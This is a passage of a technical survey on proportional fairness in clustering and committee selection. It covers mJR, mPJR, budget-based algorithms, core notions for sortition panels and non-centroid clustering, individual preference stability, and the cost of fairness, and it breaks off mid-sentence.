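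The example with four agents at a distant point and six on a two-by-three grid shows how much weaker mJR is than exact proportional fairness. Suppose three of the four centres are at the distant point and one is at the top middle of the grid. The quota is three, and whenever three grid agents are within 1 of the same location, at least one of them is within 1 of the top middle, so the clustering satisfies mJR. But it is not proportionally fair, because the three agents in the bottom row are 2, 1 and 2 away from the centre, and a centre at the bottom middle would reduce these distances to 1, 0 and 1.

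### Larger groups and their share of centres

In this clustering, three of the four centres are at the distant point, where they serve four of the ten agents. mJR allows this because it requires only one centre near one member of a group, however large the group is. *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space* (2025) describes this as a major weakness of fairness notions that require only one nearby representative.

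The problem is more extreme in the example by Aziz and colleagues, which has eleven centres, 10,000 agents at position 0 and 1,000 at position 1. The clustering that gives the 10,000 only one centre also satisfies mJR and is in the transferable core, since every agent is at distance zero from a centre. Aziz and colleagues argue that a fair clustering should at least satisfy what they call unanimous proportionality, which requires that if ℓ·n/k agents share one location, the ℓ allowed locations closest to them get centres. This would give the 10,000 agents ten centres.

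People who live in almost the same place should have a similar claim. Aziz and colleagues therefore propose proportionally representative fairness. When centres can go only at a given finite set of locations, it requires the following for every whole number ℓ, every distance r and every group S of at least ℓ·n/k agents:

If at least ℓ allowed locations are within r of every member of S, then at least ℓ centres are within r of some member of S.

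For ℓ = 1, this is mJR. Kellerhals and Peters show that the full condition is the metric version of proportional justified representation from voting, so they call it mPJR. On the grid, the six agents are enough to claim two centres, since that takes only 2 · 2.5 = 5 agents. The top middle and the bottom middle are both within 2 of all six agents, so at least two centres have to be within 2 of some agent on the grid. The clustering with only one centre on the grid therefore fails.

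When centres can go anywhere, Aziz and colleagues use a version that depends only on the agents. If no two members of S are more than r apart, at least ℓ centres must each be within r of some member. This can be satisfied in some cases where exact proportional fairness is impossible. For the six agents at the corners of two distant triangles, with three centres, it is enough to put one centre in the middle of each triangle and the third somewhere between the two. This version doesn't work when the available land is far from where people live, because no centre could be close enough.

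The ℓ centres need not all be near the same person. A stronger condition, called extended justified representation in voting, would require at least one member of S to have ℓ centres within r. For some populations, no clustering satisfies the metric version of this condition at every distance.

### Buying centres with a budget

Greedy Capture cannot satisfy proportionally representative fairness, because a centre removes every agent within its reach, not just n/k of them. In the example with 10,000 agents at one point, a single centre serves all of them at radius 0. The algorithm then opens one centre for the other 1,000 agents and stops with nine centres unused. Running it again with the unused centres fixes some cases but not all.

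Aziz and colleagues replace the removal of agents with payments. Their algorithm adapts a voting method called the expanding approvals rule:

1. Give every agent a budget of k/n, so that the whole population has k. Opening a centre costs 1.
2. Grow a ball around every allowed location at the same speed.
3. When the agents in the ball around an unopened location have at least 1 left between them, open a centre there and deduct exactly 1 from their budgets.
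4. Stop when k centres are open.

In the example, the 10,000 agents have a combined budget of 10 and buy ten centres at radius 0, while the other 1,000 buy one.

In the grid example, each agent starts with 0.4. At radius 0, the four agents at the distant point have 1.6 between them and buy a centre, which leaves them 0.6. At radius 1, the ball around the top middle holds four agents, who also have 1.6 and pay 0.25 each for a centre. The four agents within 1 of the bottom middle now have 0.4, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.15, a total of 1.1, so they buy the third centre. The agents in both areas have exactly 1 left in total, which buys the last centre once a single ball contains everyone who still has money.

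The payments guarantee that if a group of ℓ·n/k agents has ℓ allowed locations within r of every member, then at least ℓ centres will each be within r of some member. Suppose there were fewer than ℓ such centres. The group started with a budget of at least ℓ. Up to radius r, its members could only have paid for centres within r of themselves, and together they paid at most 1 for each, so they still have at least 1. At least one of their ℓ shared locations is unopened, but the algorithm would already have opened a centre there, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on how agents in a ball split the cost, so a planner can choose any rule, such as equal payments.

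Because mPJR implies mJR, the algorithm still achieves 2.414-proportional fairness, 2-individual fairness and the same bound for the transferable core. Its running time is proportional to m·n·log n + k·m·n, where m is the number of allowed locations. If centres can go anywhere, running it on the agents' own locations is fast and gives a factor of 3 for proportional fairness. The version of the condition for unrestricted locations guarantees only (3 + √17)/2 ≈ 3.56.

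The case for the stricter condition depends on whether people benefit from a second centre. With ten agents and five centres, the quota is two, so the four agents at the distant point must receive at least two centres there. If people care only about the nearest centre, the second one helps nobody and could instead have shortened someone's trip on the grid. Kellerhals and Peters consider mJR more sensible for ordinary clustering and mPJR better for political settings, in which centres have votes.

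Neither fairness condition ensures that agents report their locations truthfully. Aziz and colleagues prove that even with two centres, any rule that always satisfies proportionally representative fairness will in some cases let an agent benefit from lying. The agent's nearest and second-nearest centres are then both at least as close as they would be under a truthful report, and at least one is closer.

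### Panels in which several members matter

Proportional shares matter most when the centres are people who make decisions, as in citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen from the public by lot (sortition). *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) mentions assemblies on climate change in Belgium, France and the United Kingdom, and one on abortion in Ireland that led to a referendum and legalisation. A person may care about several assembly members who resemble them, not just the one who resembles them most.

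Ebadian and Micha define a version of the core for this. Write d_q(i, X) for the distance from agent i to the q-th closest centre. A clustering X is in the α-q-core if there is no group of at least ℓ·n/k agents, for any whole number ℓ, and no set Y of at least q and at most ℓ locations such that

α · d_q(i, Y) < d_q(i, X) for every member i.

For q = 1, this is α-proportional fairness.

The same ten agents could be given five centres, with three at the distant point, one at the top middle of the grid and one at the bottom middle. This clustering is exactly proportionally fair. But the quota is two agents per centre, so the six agents on the grid can propose three centres. If all three were on the grid, their third-closest centre would be at most 3 away. It is now at the distant point, at least 10 away. The clustering is therefore in the α-3-core only for α of at least 10/3.

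The budget algorithm of Aziz and colleagues does well by this measure too. Kellerhals and Peters prove that any clustering that satisfies mPJR is in the 5-q-core for every q at once. If the algorithm considers only the agents' own locations, the factor improves to 4, and this holds even against coalitions that propose other locations. The proof is short:

1. Suppose ℓ·n/k agents propose a set Y of at most ℓ locations. Ask each of them to mark the q closest locations in Y. This produces at least q·ℓ·n/k marks, so some location y receives at least q·n/k of them.
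2. Let i be the agent farthest from y among those who marked it, at distance D. Any two of these agents are within 2D of each other.
3. There are at least q of these agents, and their own locations are all allowed. By mPJR, at least q centres are within 2D of some agent in this group, and therefore within 4D of i.
4. Agent i marked y as one of its q closest proposed locations, so its q-th closest one is at least D away. The proposal would therefore shrink i's distance to its q-th closest centre by a factor of at most 4.

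This method picks a specific panel. A simple lottery gives everyone the same chance of selection, k/n, but it can produce unrepresentative panels. If three of the 300 people on the road are chosen at random, the suburb, with a third of the population, has nobody on the panel about 29% of the time. Ebadian and Micha also consider whether a lottery is in the core on average over all the panels it might produce. They show that, for q < k, no lottery with equal chances can guarantee even this.

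They therefore developed Fair Greedy Capture, which works as follows for a chosen q:

1. Grow a ball around every person at the same speed.
2. When a ball holds at least q·n/k people who are still in the pool, pick q of them at random and remove q·n/k people, rounded up, from the pool.
3. Fill any remaining seats with a final draw that makes everyone's chance exactly k/n.

With q = 1, every panel drawn from the 300 people has one member from each town and one from the suburb, and each person has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen.

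Kellerhals and Peters prove that every panel Fair Greedy Capture can produce is in the α-q-core with α = (3 + √17)/2 ≈ 3.56, for the q that the organisers chose. Ebadian and Micha's original analysis gave about 5.7 for q above 1. For q = 1, the factor is worse than Greedy Capture's 2.414 because the panel member is a random person in the ball, who can be two radii away from someone else in it, whereas Greedy Capture's centre is within one radius of everyone in the ball.

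| Method | Factor for the q-core | Values of q | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget algorithm, any finite set of locations | 5 | all at once | no |
| Budget algorithm, agents' locations only | 4 | all at once | no |
| Fair Greedy Capture | 3.56 | one chosen in advance | yes |
| Revised Fair Greedy Capture | 6 | all at once | yes |

The last row is a later version by Ebadian and Micha. Their lower bound for lotteries with equal chances is 2, so a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

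### Larger coalitions with no minimum gain

Requiring larger coalitions is enough to guarantee a stable solution when every member of a coalition must gain, although it was not enough on its own for the transferable core in general metric spaces. Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, studied this for elections, where voters may only be able to say which committee they prefer and not by how much. They call a committee of size k c-approximately stable if, for every alternative committee of size t, fewer than c·t·n/k of the n voters strictly prefer the alternative. They proved that, for some constant c, such a committee always exists if voters never object to additional members, and that c cannot be below 2 in general.

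For elections in which voters approve or disapprove of each candidate, *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (Gao, Sun and Vondrák, 2025) lowered the constant from 16 to 3.651. Sequential Phragmén, a voting rule in which voters also pay for candidates, then lowered it to 2. In September 2026, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* lowered it to 1.

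That proof also uses budgets. Every voter has a budget of 1, pays for committee members they approve and keeps the rest in reserve. The committee is in the core if the payments meet three conditions:

- Each voter's reserve is at least as large as their payment to any one member.
- No committee member receives more than n/k.
- For every candidate outside the committee, the voters who approve that candidate have less than n/k in reserve between them.

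To see why, suppose every voter in a group S approves more candidates in another committee T than in the current one. Let each voter pay the same as before for every current member who is also in T, and their full reserve for every new candidate they approve. Each approved member missing from T can then be matched with a different new candidate, who receives at least as much from that voter. At least one more new candidate also receives the reserve. So every voter in S pays at least 1, and T receives at least |S| in total. But no candidate in T can receive more than n/k from the group, and the new ones receive less. So |S| is less than |T|·n/k, and the group is too small to demand T.

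In the expanding approvals algorithm, voters may spend their whole budget. The new method instead searches for a committee and payments that spread each voter's budget as evenly as possible. The proof assistant Lean has verified the result for the Hare quota.

If we fix a distance r and let agents approve every location within r, there is always a committee in the core. This doesn't solve the problem for clustering, because a clustering would have to be in the core for every r at once. Such a clustering would satisfy the metric version of extended justified representation, which can be impossible.

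Agents in clustering are like voters who rank the candidates, nearest first, and judge a committee by its best member. The core can be empty for such voters, but a stable committee always exists if a group needs at least c·n/k members to object, for a large enough constant c. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, report that the best known c has fallen from 16 to 9.82 and then to 5.03. There is therefore always a clustering for which no group of 5.03·n/k or more agents would all be closer to some new centre than to their nearest existing one.

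Song and colleagues also prove a bound that is better when there are few centres. It concerns voters who all prefer the same outside candidate to the whole committee. In clustering this covers all coalitions, since a group that blocks with several centres always contains a large enough group that blocks with one. They show that for every β between 0 and 1, there is a committee of size k such that no outside candidate is preferred to all its members by more than a share

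β + (1 − β)^k

of the voters. With the best choice of β, this gives the following size factors, which are multiples of n/k:

| Centres k | Size factor that is always achievable | No guarantee possible below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 1.82 |
| 50 | 4.76 | 1.96 |

The last column is 2k/(k + 1), also from Song and colleagues. An example with three centres shows where the 1.50 comes from. Two distant villages each have 100 residents and 100 possible locations, numbered from 1 to 100. Resident 1 ranks the locations in order, resident 2 starts at location 2 and puts location 1 last, and so on around the circle. One of the villages gets at most one centre. If this centre is at location 7, everyone except resident 7 prefers location 6, and wherever else it is, 99 residents likewise prefer the previous location on the circle. The 99 residents who block are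 1.485 times the quota of 66.7, and larger villages bring this ratio as close to 1.5 as we like.

The distances in each village can be 1.01 km to a resident's favourite location, 1.02 km to the next and so on up to 2 km. Moving the centre would then bring each of the 99 residents only 10 metres closer, so they would have no claim under 2.414-proportional fairness. However, that criterion would let a coalition of exactly n/k people block if everyone's distance shrank by more than a factor of 2.414, while the same coalition could not block under a rule that only raises the required size.

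## Fairness when people care about who shares their cluster

Students care a great deal about who else is in their class, whereas park visitors, apart from crowding, have no reason to care who else uses the park. Some clustering problems involve only groups, without centres. In clustered federated learning, for example, hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their data, and a hospital gets a more useful model if the others in its cluster have similar patients.

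Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, extended the core to such problems. A clustering is now a division of the n agents into at most k clusters. An agent's loss measures how badly a group S suits agent i, who is one of its members. They study two versions:

- average loss: the sum of d(i, j) over all members j of S, divided by |S|
- maximum loss: the largest d(i, j) over all members j of S

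Write C(i) for the cluster that contains agent i. A clustering is in the α-core if there is no group S of at least n/k agents such that

α · loss of i in S < loss of i in C(i) for every agent i in S.

With α = 1, this means that no group that meets the quota would unanimously prefer to be a cluster of its own.

### Teachers and classmates

Suppose a language school divides six students into three classes, so a group of two meets the quota. The students have had 0, 10, 60, 1000, 1050 and 1060 hours of lessons.

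First, suppose the students care only about the level of the teaching, which plays the role of the centre. Teaching at levels 10, 1000 and 1060, with each student in the nearest class, gives the classes {0, 10, 60}, {1000} and {1050, 1060}. This is exactly proportionally fair. The student at 0 would gain only from a level below 10 and the student at 60 only from one above 10, so no new level would be better for both.

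Now suppose the students care about their classmates and have maximum loss. The student at 0 has a classmate 60 hours ahead, and the student at 10 has one 50 hours ahead. If these two formed their own class, they would be only 10 hours apart, so they block. They object only to sharing a class with the student at 60, which wouldn't matter to them if they cared only about the teaching level.

The only division in the core for maximum loss is {0, 10}, {60, 1000} and {1050, 1060}. If the students at 0 and 10 are not a class of two, they block unless one of them is alone. If one is alone, too few classes remain for the others, and the student at 60 can then block with the other beginner. The same applies at the advanced end. The student at 60 is therefore put with a classmate 940 hours ahead and cannot change this, because neither beginner would gain by taking them in. Many people would not call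 this fair, but the core only protects groups whose members all want to be together.

No choice of teaching levels makes this division fair by the earlier standard either. The level of the beginners' class can match at most one of its two students. The level of the mixed class is at least 470 hours from one of its students, say the one at 60. That student and the unmatched beginner would both gain from a class at that beginner's level. Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, use a similar example with six agents to show that, for any pair of constant factors for the two cores, there are cases where no single clustering achieves both.

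### Greedy Capture without centres

Caragiannis and colleagues adapt Greedy Capture as follows:

1. Grow a ball around every unassigned agent at the same speed.
2. When a ball holds ⌈n/k⌉ unassigned agents, make them a cluster and remove them.
3. When fewer than ⌈n/k⌉ agents remain, put them together in a last cluster.

In the original algorithm, the ball around an open centre keeps growing, and finally everyone uses the nearest centre. Neither step is safe when people care about who shares their cluster, because a newcomer can raise the others' distance to the farthest member of the cluster from zero to any number, even though their distances to the centre don't change.

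For maximum loss, the algorithm always finds a clustering in the 2-core. Suppose a group S wants to leave, and let i be the first of its members to join a cluster. If the ball that captured i had radius R, everyone in i's cluster is within 2R of i. All of S was still unassigned at that moment, so some member of S must be at least R from i, or a ball around i would have filled first. Agent i's maximum loss is at most 2R in its current cluster and at least R in S, so leaving reduces it by a factor of at most 2.

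The same argument is much weaker for average loss, because S may contain only one member at distance R from i while all the others live next door. The guarantee is then only 2⌈n/k⌉ − 3. Take two clusters and 100 agents on a line:

| Position | 0 | 100 | 101 | 200 | 299 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 1 |

The ball around 200 is the first to hold 50 agents, when its radius reaches 99 and it takes in the agent at 101 and the 48 agents at 299. Everyone else, including the agent at 1,000,000, goes into the second cluster. The 50 agents at 0, 100 and 101 would all prefer a cluster of their own. The agent at 101 gains the least. Its maximum loss would fall from 198 to 101, a factor of 1.96, but its average loss would fall from 192 to 5, a factor of about 39.

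With centres, the proof of the 2.414 guarantee also uses a second member of the coalition, j, who could switch to i's centre. Here j cannot join i's cluster at will, so the proof can use only i.

Requiring larger coalitions helps, as it did for the transferable core. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no group of at least δ·n/k agents can reduce all its members' average losses by a factor of more than 2δ/(δ − 1), for any δ > 1. For groups of twice the quota, the factor is 4. They could not determine whether some constant factor is always achievable for average loss without this requirement. They show that factors below (1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.366 are not always achievable, and that the exact core can be empty even on a line.

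If agents can have any preferences over groups, no finite factor can be guaranteed. Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, form two clusters. A, B and C each want to be in a pair, and A would most like to be with B, B with C, and C with A. None of them can stand D. Whatever the clustering, two of A, B and C can pair off and both reduce their loss by an infinite factor.

### The core for maximum loss can be empty

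Caragiannis and colleagues showed that the exact core for maximum loss is never empty on a line, and asked whether this holds in general. Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2025), in *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty*, proved that it does not.

Their smallest example has nine agents and three clusters, so the quota is three. Two agents live at P, one at Q and two at R. Agents a, b and c each have their own location, and the ninth agent, w, is extremely far from everyone. The important distances are:

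- a is 1.149 from P, 1 from Q and 1 from b
- b is 2 from Q and 1.741 from R
- c is 1.320 from P and 1.516 from R

All other distances among these eight agents are more than 2. Any cluster containing w is bad for its other members, so the other agents compete for places in the two remaining clusters. The following table starts with one clustering and lets a group of three leave at each step. Whoever loses their place ends up with w.

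| Two good clusters | With w | Group that leaves | Member who gains least |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, P, a and R, R, b | Q, c | R, R, c | R: 1.741 to 1.516 |
| P, P, a and R, R, c | Q, b | Q, a, b | a: 1.149 to 1 |
| Q, a, b and R, R, c | P, P | P, P, c | c: 1.516 to 1.320 |
| Q, a, b and P, P, c | R, R | R, R, b | b: 2 to 1.741 |
| P, P, c and R, R, b | Q, a | P, P, a | P: 1.320 to 1.149 |

After the fifth departure, the clustering is the first one again. In the sequence 2, 1.741, 1.516, 1.320, 1.149, 1, each number is 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.149 times the next, so everyone who leaves gains by at least this factor. Bredereck and colleagues checked all the other clusterings and found that a group can gain at least this much in each of them. The best factor that can be guaranteed for maximum loss therefore lies between 1.149 and 2. Using a computer, they also found nine points in the plane for which no factor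 below 1.138 is achievable.

### Fully justified representation

In the example with 100 agents, the factor of 39 comes from an agent who would have almost no loss after leaving. The two agents at 0 would still be 96 away from their companions on average. Fully justified representation (FJR), a criterion that Caragiannis and colleagues take from committee voting, counts a group's complaint only if everyone would be better off after leaving than any member is now. A clustering satisfies α-FJR if there is no group S of at least n/k agents such that

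α · (largest loss of any member in S) < (smallest current loss of any member of S).

If the 50 agents who want to leave did so, their largest average loss would be 96. Their smallest current average loss is 192, so the violation is a factor of 2 instead of 39. Every clustering in the α-core satisfies α-FJR. With centres, 1-FJR is the same as metric justified representation (mJR), which Greedy Capture satisfies exactly.

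Unlike the core, exact FJR is always achievable, even with arbitrary preferences over groups. An algorithm can achieve it by repeatedly forming the most cohesive cluster from the remaining agents, meaning the group that meets the quota and whose worst-off member has the smallest loss. Suppose a group S violated FJR afterwards, and let i be its first member to join a cluster. Agent i's loss in that cluster is greater than any member's loss would be in S. But all of S was available when i's cluster formed, and S was more cohesive, so the algorithm would not have chosen i's cluster.

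Finding the most cohesive cluster is NP-hard, but Greedy Capture's clusters approximate it well enough that a single run guarantees 2-FJR for maximum loss and 4-FJR for average loss. When a ball of radius R fills, nobody in it has a loss above 2R. Any other available group that meets the quota contains two members at least R apart, so at least one of them has a maximum loss of at least R. By the triangle inequality, the two members' average distances to the group add up to at least R, so one of them has an average loss of at least R/2.

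Auditing is harder than it was with centres because one can no longer count the people who would gain from a given location. Whether someone gains now depends on who else leaves. Caragiannis and colleagues can estimate how badly a clustering violates FJR to within a factor of 2 for maximum loss and 4 for average loss. For maximum loss, no fast method can improve on the factor of 2 unless P = NP. They leave open whether any fast method can estimate violations of the core to within a constant factor.

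### When the centre and the companions both matter

How well a final project suits a student depends on both the topic and the teammates. Cookson, Shah and Yu model this by summing an agent's distance to its cluster's centre and its distance to the cluster's farthest member. The two distances may measure different things, since two close friends can have opposite tastes in topics. Cookson, Shah and Yu prove that a clustering in the 3-core always exists.

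Their algorithm allows agents to change clusters, but only under strict conditions. It first forms the most cohesive clusters one by one, each with its best centre, and records the largest loss r in each. An agent may then move to another cluster if two conditions hold:

- **The hosts do not suffer much.** None of the cluster's original members would end up with a loss above 1.5·r because of the newcomer.
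- **The newcomer is sure to benefit.** The agent's new loss has a lower upper limit than its old one, whatever the other agents do.

Suppose a group S could block at a factor of 3 with a new centre y. Let i be the first member of S to join a cluster, and let r be the recorded loss of that cluster. Agent i's loss is then still at most 1.5·r. Let j be the member with the largest loss in S, which is at least r, because otherwise S would have been more cohesive. There are two cases:

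- If j was allowed to join i's cluster, the triangle inequality limits j's current loss to its loss in S plus 2r. This is at most three times its loss in S.
- If j was not allowed to join, some original member would have suffered too much. This is possible only if j is more than 0.5·r from i. Agent i's loss in S is then also more than 0.5·r, so leaving would reduce it by a factor of less than 3.

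In both cases, someone in S gains too little. The limit of 1.5·r balances the two cases. A higher limit would let more agents move but increase their hosts' losses.

The algorithm is slow because it has to find the most cohesive clusters. With a fast approximation, the guarantee becomes 3 + 2√3 ≈ 6.46. Cookson, Shah and Yu give a lower bound of 2. If all distances between companions are zero, the problem is the same as clustering with centres, so the newer lower bound of 2.1508 also applies here.

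Exact FJR is always achievable for the combined loss too. If both losses use the same distances, running the centre-free version of Greedy Capture and then giving each cluster the centre nearest to the middle of its ball achieves 5-FJR for the centre loss and 2-FJR for the companion loss at once. For the core, no algorithm can guarantee constant factors for both losses simultaneously.

### Stability against one person's move

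The core concerns whether a group would form its own cluster, but a single agent might also prefer to join another existing cluster. *Individual Preference Stability for Clustering* (Ahmadi, Awasthi and colleagues, 2022) calls a clustering stable if each agent's average distance to the other members of its own cluster is no greater than its average distance to the members of any other cluster. An agent alone in a cluster always counts as stable. The definition has no quota and does not require the consent of the cluster that an agent wants to join.

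The six language students show that neither condition implies the other. The classes {0, 10, 60}, {1000} and {1050, 1060} satisfy individual preference stability because no student is closer on average to another class, but the students at 0 and 10 would leave together to form their own class. The classes {0, 10}, {60, 1000} and {1050, 1060} are in the core for maximum loss, but the student at 60 would rather join the beginners, who are 55 hours away on average, than stay with a classmate who is 940 hours away.

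On a line, a stable clustering in this sense always exists, but some sets of four points in the plane have none. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example with two clusters, if x₁ is alone, x₄ joins it because x₁ is 0.71 away and the other two points are 0.715 away on average. Then x₁ leaves to join the other two points, which are only 0.68 away from it on average. In general, it is NP-hard to decide whether a stable clustering exists, even with two clusters.

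Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Constant Approximation for Individual Preference Stable Clustering* that it is always possible to quickly find a clustering in which no agent's average distance to its own cluster is more than a constant times its average distance to any other cluster. No result this strong is known for the core with average loss, but the condition can be easy to satisfy. They show that when distances are measured in steps through a network, assigning agents to clusters at random achieves a constant factor if there are few enough clusters. They therefore also require the clusters to be compact, with diameters within a constant factor of the optimal k-center cost.

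A natural way to reach stability is to let people switch clusters one at a time. *Scalable Algorithms for Individual Preference Stable Clustering* (Mosenzon and Vakilian, 2024) shows that this process always stops if people switch only when their average distance would fall by a factor of more than 2 log n. It also proves that an exactly stable clustering always exists if people care about their distance to the farthest member of their cluster instead of the average. The core for maximum loss can be empty, so in this case it is easier to satisfy individuals than groups.

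Economists and computer scientists study similar questions as hedonic games, in which agents have preferences over the coalitions they might belong to and the outcome is a division into coalitions (Aziz and Savani, 2016, *Hedonic games*). Individual preference stability corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by moving alone. Stable outcomes may not exist here either. Brandl, Brandt and Strobel show this for the core and for two kinds of stability against individual moves, in games where agents care about the average value of their companions.

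The core of a hedonic game has no quota, so groups of any size can leave. With distances as losses, an agent alone has a loss of zero, so anyone with a companion at a positive distance would leave. Then k clusters could satisfy everyone only if the agents were at no more than k different locations. The quota prevents this by letting only groups of at least n/k agents leave.

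## Can a clustering be both fair and cheap?

Greedy Capture finds a nearly fair clustering without taking total distance into account. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two centres and two towns, one with 60% of the people and the other with 40%. The quota is half the population, so the algorithm opens a centre in the larger town, and the planner may put the second one there too. The smaller town is below the quota and cannot block this, but a centre in each town would be just as fair and give a much smaller total distance.

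Searching for the fair clustering with the lowest cost is therefore worthwhile, but even its cost can be far above the minimum over all clusterings. In the example with 300 people, its k-median cost is ten times the minimum, and Chen and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit.

### Six people and three centres

Their proof uses six people and three centres, so a group of two meets the quota. Two people live at a, two at b, one at c and one at d. The distance from a to b is 1 km, and all other distances between these places are very large, say 1,000 km. Centres can go at any of the four places.

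| Centres | k-median cost | k-means cost | k-center cost | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | nobody |
| a, c, d | 2 | 2 | 1 | the two people at b |

A fair clustering needs centres at both a and b, because otherwise two people who live together could cut their distance to zero with a centre of their own. This leaves one centre for c and d, so somebody has to travel 1,000 km. The clustering that minimises all three objectives has centres at c and d and one shared by a and b. Moving c and d farther away makes the fair clustering worse than this one by as large a factor as we like.

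Individual fairness leads to the same conflict. The fair radius is 0 for the people at a and b and 1,000 km for the people at c and d, so the first plan is exactly fair and the second is not β-individually fair for any β.

Approximate fairness doesn't help either. Any clustering that costs less than 1,000 km has centres at both c and d, so one of the pairs has no centre and can block for every α. A similar problem arises when the members of each pair live near each other rather than at the same address. Suppose they live 100 metres apart, and the two pairs are at least 1 km from each other. The pair without a centre could put one at either member's home, and both members would be at least ten times closer to it than to any existing centre, so they block for every α below 10. The same argument works for larger α if the members of each pair live closer together.

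The k-center objective, which minimises the distance of whoever is worst off, can also conflict with proportional fairness. Chen and colleagues regard it as a competing idea of fairness, and they illustrate the difference with twelve people and two centres. A simpler version places three people at 0 km, six at 10 km and three at 20 km along a road. The k-center optimum is 5 km, and every plan that achieves it leaves the six people in the middle 5 km from a centre. Those six are half the population, so they can block any such plan with a centre at 10. Centres at 10 and 20 are proportionally fair. The longest trip is then 10 km instead of 5, but the total distance is 30 km, compared with 60 km for centres at 5 and 15. This fair plan is also optimal for k-median.

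### Remote people and large groups

A centre lowers the clustering objective by the total distance it saves the people who use it. A quota depends only on the number of people. The two rules therefore conflict when a few people live far away and many live close together.

Mahabadi and Vakilian (2020), in *Individual Fairness for k-Clustering*, show that the clustering that minimises the objective can be arbitrarily far from individually fair. A version of their example has ten centres, nine villages of 110 people and nine hermits. The villages are 2 km from one another, and each hermit lives M km from everybody else. There are 999 people, so the quota is 100, and every village is entitled to a centre.

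Under k-median, a new centre in a village without one saves its 110 residents 2 km each, or 220 km in total, while a centre for a hermit saves M km. If M is more than 220, the k-median optimum gives every hermit a centre, and the 990 villagers share the one that is left. Under k-means, the savings are 110 × 2² = 440 for the village and M² for the hermit, so the hermits get centres first once M is more than 21. Under k-center, they do so once M is more than 2, because that objective depends only on the longest trip, not on how many people make it.

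The fair plan puts a centre in every village and leaves one for the hermits. If M is 300, the total distance rises from 1,760 km to 2,400 km, which many people would accept so that 880 more villagers have a centre where they live. If M is 10,000, the total rises to 80,000 km. The strongest objection to proportional fairness is that it requires the same plan in both cases, however much the eight unserved hermits lose.

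The cheap plan has the opposite problem. It gives nine of the ten centres to 1% of the population, and however large a village grows, a hermit who lives far enough away still takes priority over it. Which problem is worse depends on what the distances mean. If the centres are emergency hospitals, a long trip is a hardship, so it makes sense to count kilometres. If they are seats on a citizens' panel, a large distance means that someone is unusual, and it is hard to see why their claim to a seat should keep growing the more unusual they are.

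### Two ways to measure the cost

The price of fairness is the ratio of the cost of a fair solution to the cost of a solution that ignores fairness. *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* (Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues, 2021) studies it for a different criterion, which requires every cluster to contain people from each group in set proportions. The price is also unbounded under this criterion. If every cluster must be half red and half blue, the cost grows without limit as the red points move away from the blue ones, while the cost of the cheapest unconstrained clustering stays the same.

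They therefore reverse the problem by setting a limit on the cost and minimising unfairness within it. One of their reasons is that, under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, an organisation may be able to justify an unfair clustering by showing that a fair one would harm its business. This approach is useful when there are compromises to choose from, but for the six people there are none, because any cost limit below 1,000 km excludes every α-proportionally fair clustering.

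Most research on proportional and individual fairness keeps fairness as the constraint but changes the benchmark to the cheapest clustering that meets a chosen fairness target. For the six people, this benchmark is 1,000 km, and the plan with centres at a, b and c matches it. Finding the cheapest fair clustering is hard in general, since even deciding whether an exactly individually fair clustering exists is NP-complete. The algorithms therefore have separate guarantees for cost and fairness. With a cost factor of 8 and a fairness factor of 3, for example, the result costs at most eight times as much as the benchmark and misses the fairness target by a factor of at most 3. Because the algorithm may violate the target, its result can cost less than the benchmark.

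These guarantees apply only when some clustering meets the target. For individual fairness, such a clustering always exists at β = 2. For proportional fairness, Cookson and colleagues proved in August 2026 that one always exists at α = 2 if centres can go at agents' locations. At α = 2.414, one exists in every case.

A planner who can open more centres can also avoid the conflict. Opening both the k centres that minimise the objective and the k centres of a fair clustering gives 2k centres. Extra centres never lengthen anyone's trip, so the objective is at most its minimum for k centres, and no group of n/k people can block. However, groups of n/(2k) people, the quota for 2k centres, may still be able to block. For the six people, one extra centre reduces every distance to zero.

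### Proportional fairness in a linear program

Chen and colleagues look for a cheap proportionally fair clustering by writing the problem as a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. Computers solve such programs quickly if the variables can be fractions. Write o(c) for the degree to which location c is open, from 0 to 1, and s(i, c) for the share of agent i's trips that go to c. Let R(c) be the radius of the smallest ball around location c that holds at least n/k agents. For a chosen γ, the program minimises the k-median cost

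Σ s(i, c) · d(i, c), summed over all agents i and locations c,

subject to four conditions:

1. Each agent's shares add up to 1.
2. No agent uses a location more than it is open, so s(i, c) ≤ o(c).
3. The values o(c) add up to at most k.
4. For every location c, the locations within γ · R(c) of c are open to a total degree of at least 1.

The first three conditions are standard for k-median. Chen and colleagues added the fourth, which requires one full centre, possibly split among several locations, near every place where n/k people could gather. For the six people, R(a) and R(b) are 0, so a and b must be fully open. The program can divide the remaining centre between c and d in any way, and the total distance is always 1,000 km.

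The fourth condition does not mention coalitions, but it is closely related to them. Chen and colleagues prove two facts about any clustering X:

- If X has a centre within γ · R(c) of every location c, it is (1 + γ)-proportionally fair.
- If X is ρ-proportionally fair, it has a centre within (1 + ρ) · R(c) of every location c.

These facts correspond to the links between individual and proportional fairness, with R(c) in place of an agent's fair radius, and the same arguments prove them. They also apply to locations with no agents.

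Suppose some ρ-proportionally fair clustering has k-median cost K. By the second fact with γ = 1 + ρ, this clustering satisfies all four conditions, so the minimum of the program is at most K. The remaining task is to turn the pieces into whole centres without raising the cost or the distances too much.

### From pieces to whole centres

For this step, Chen and colleagues adapt a method that Charikar, Guha, Tardos and Shmoys published in 2002 for ordinary k-median. It requires every agent's location to be an allowed location, and it works in four steps:

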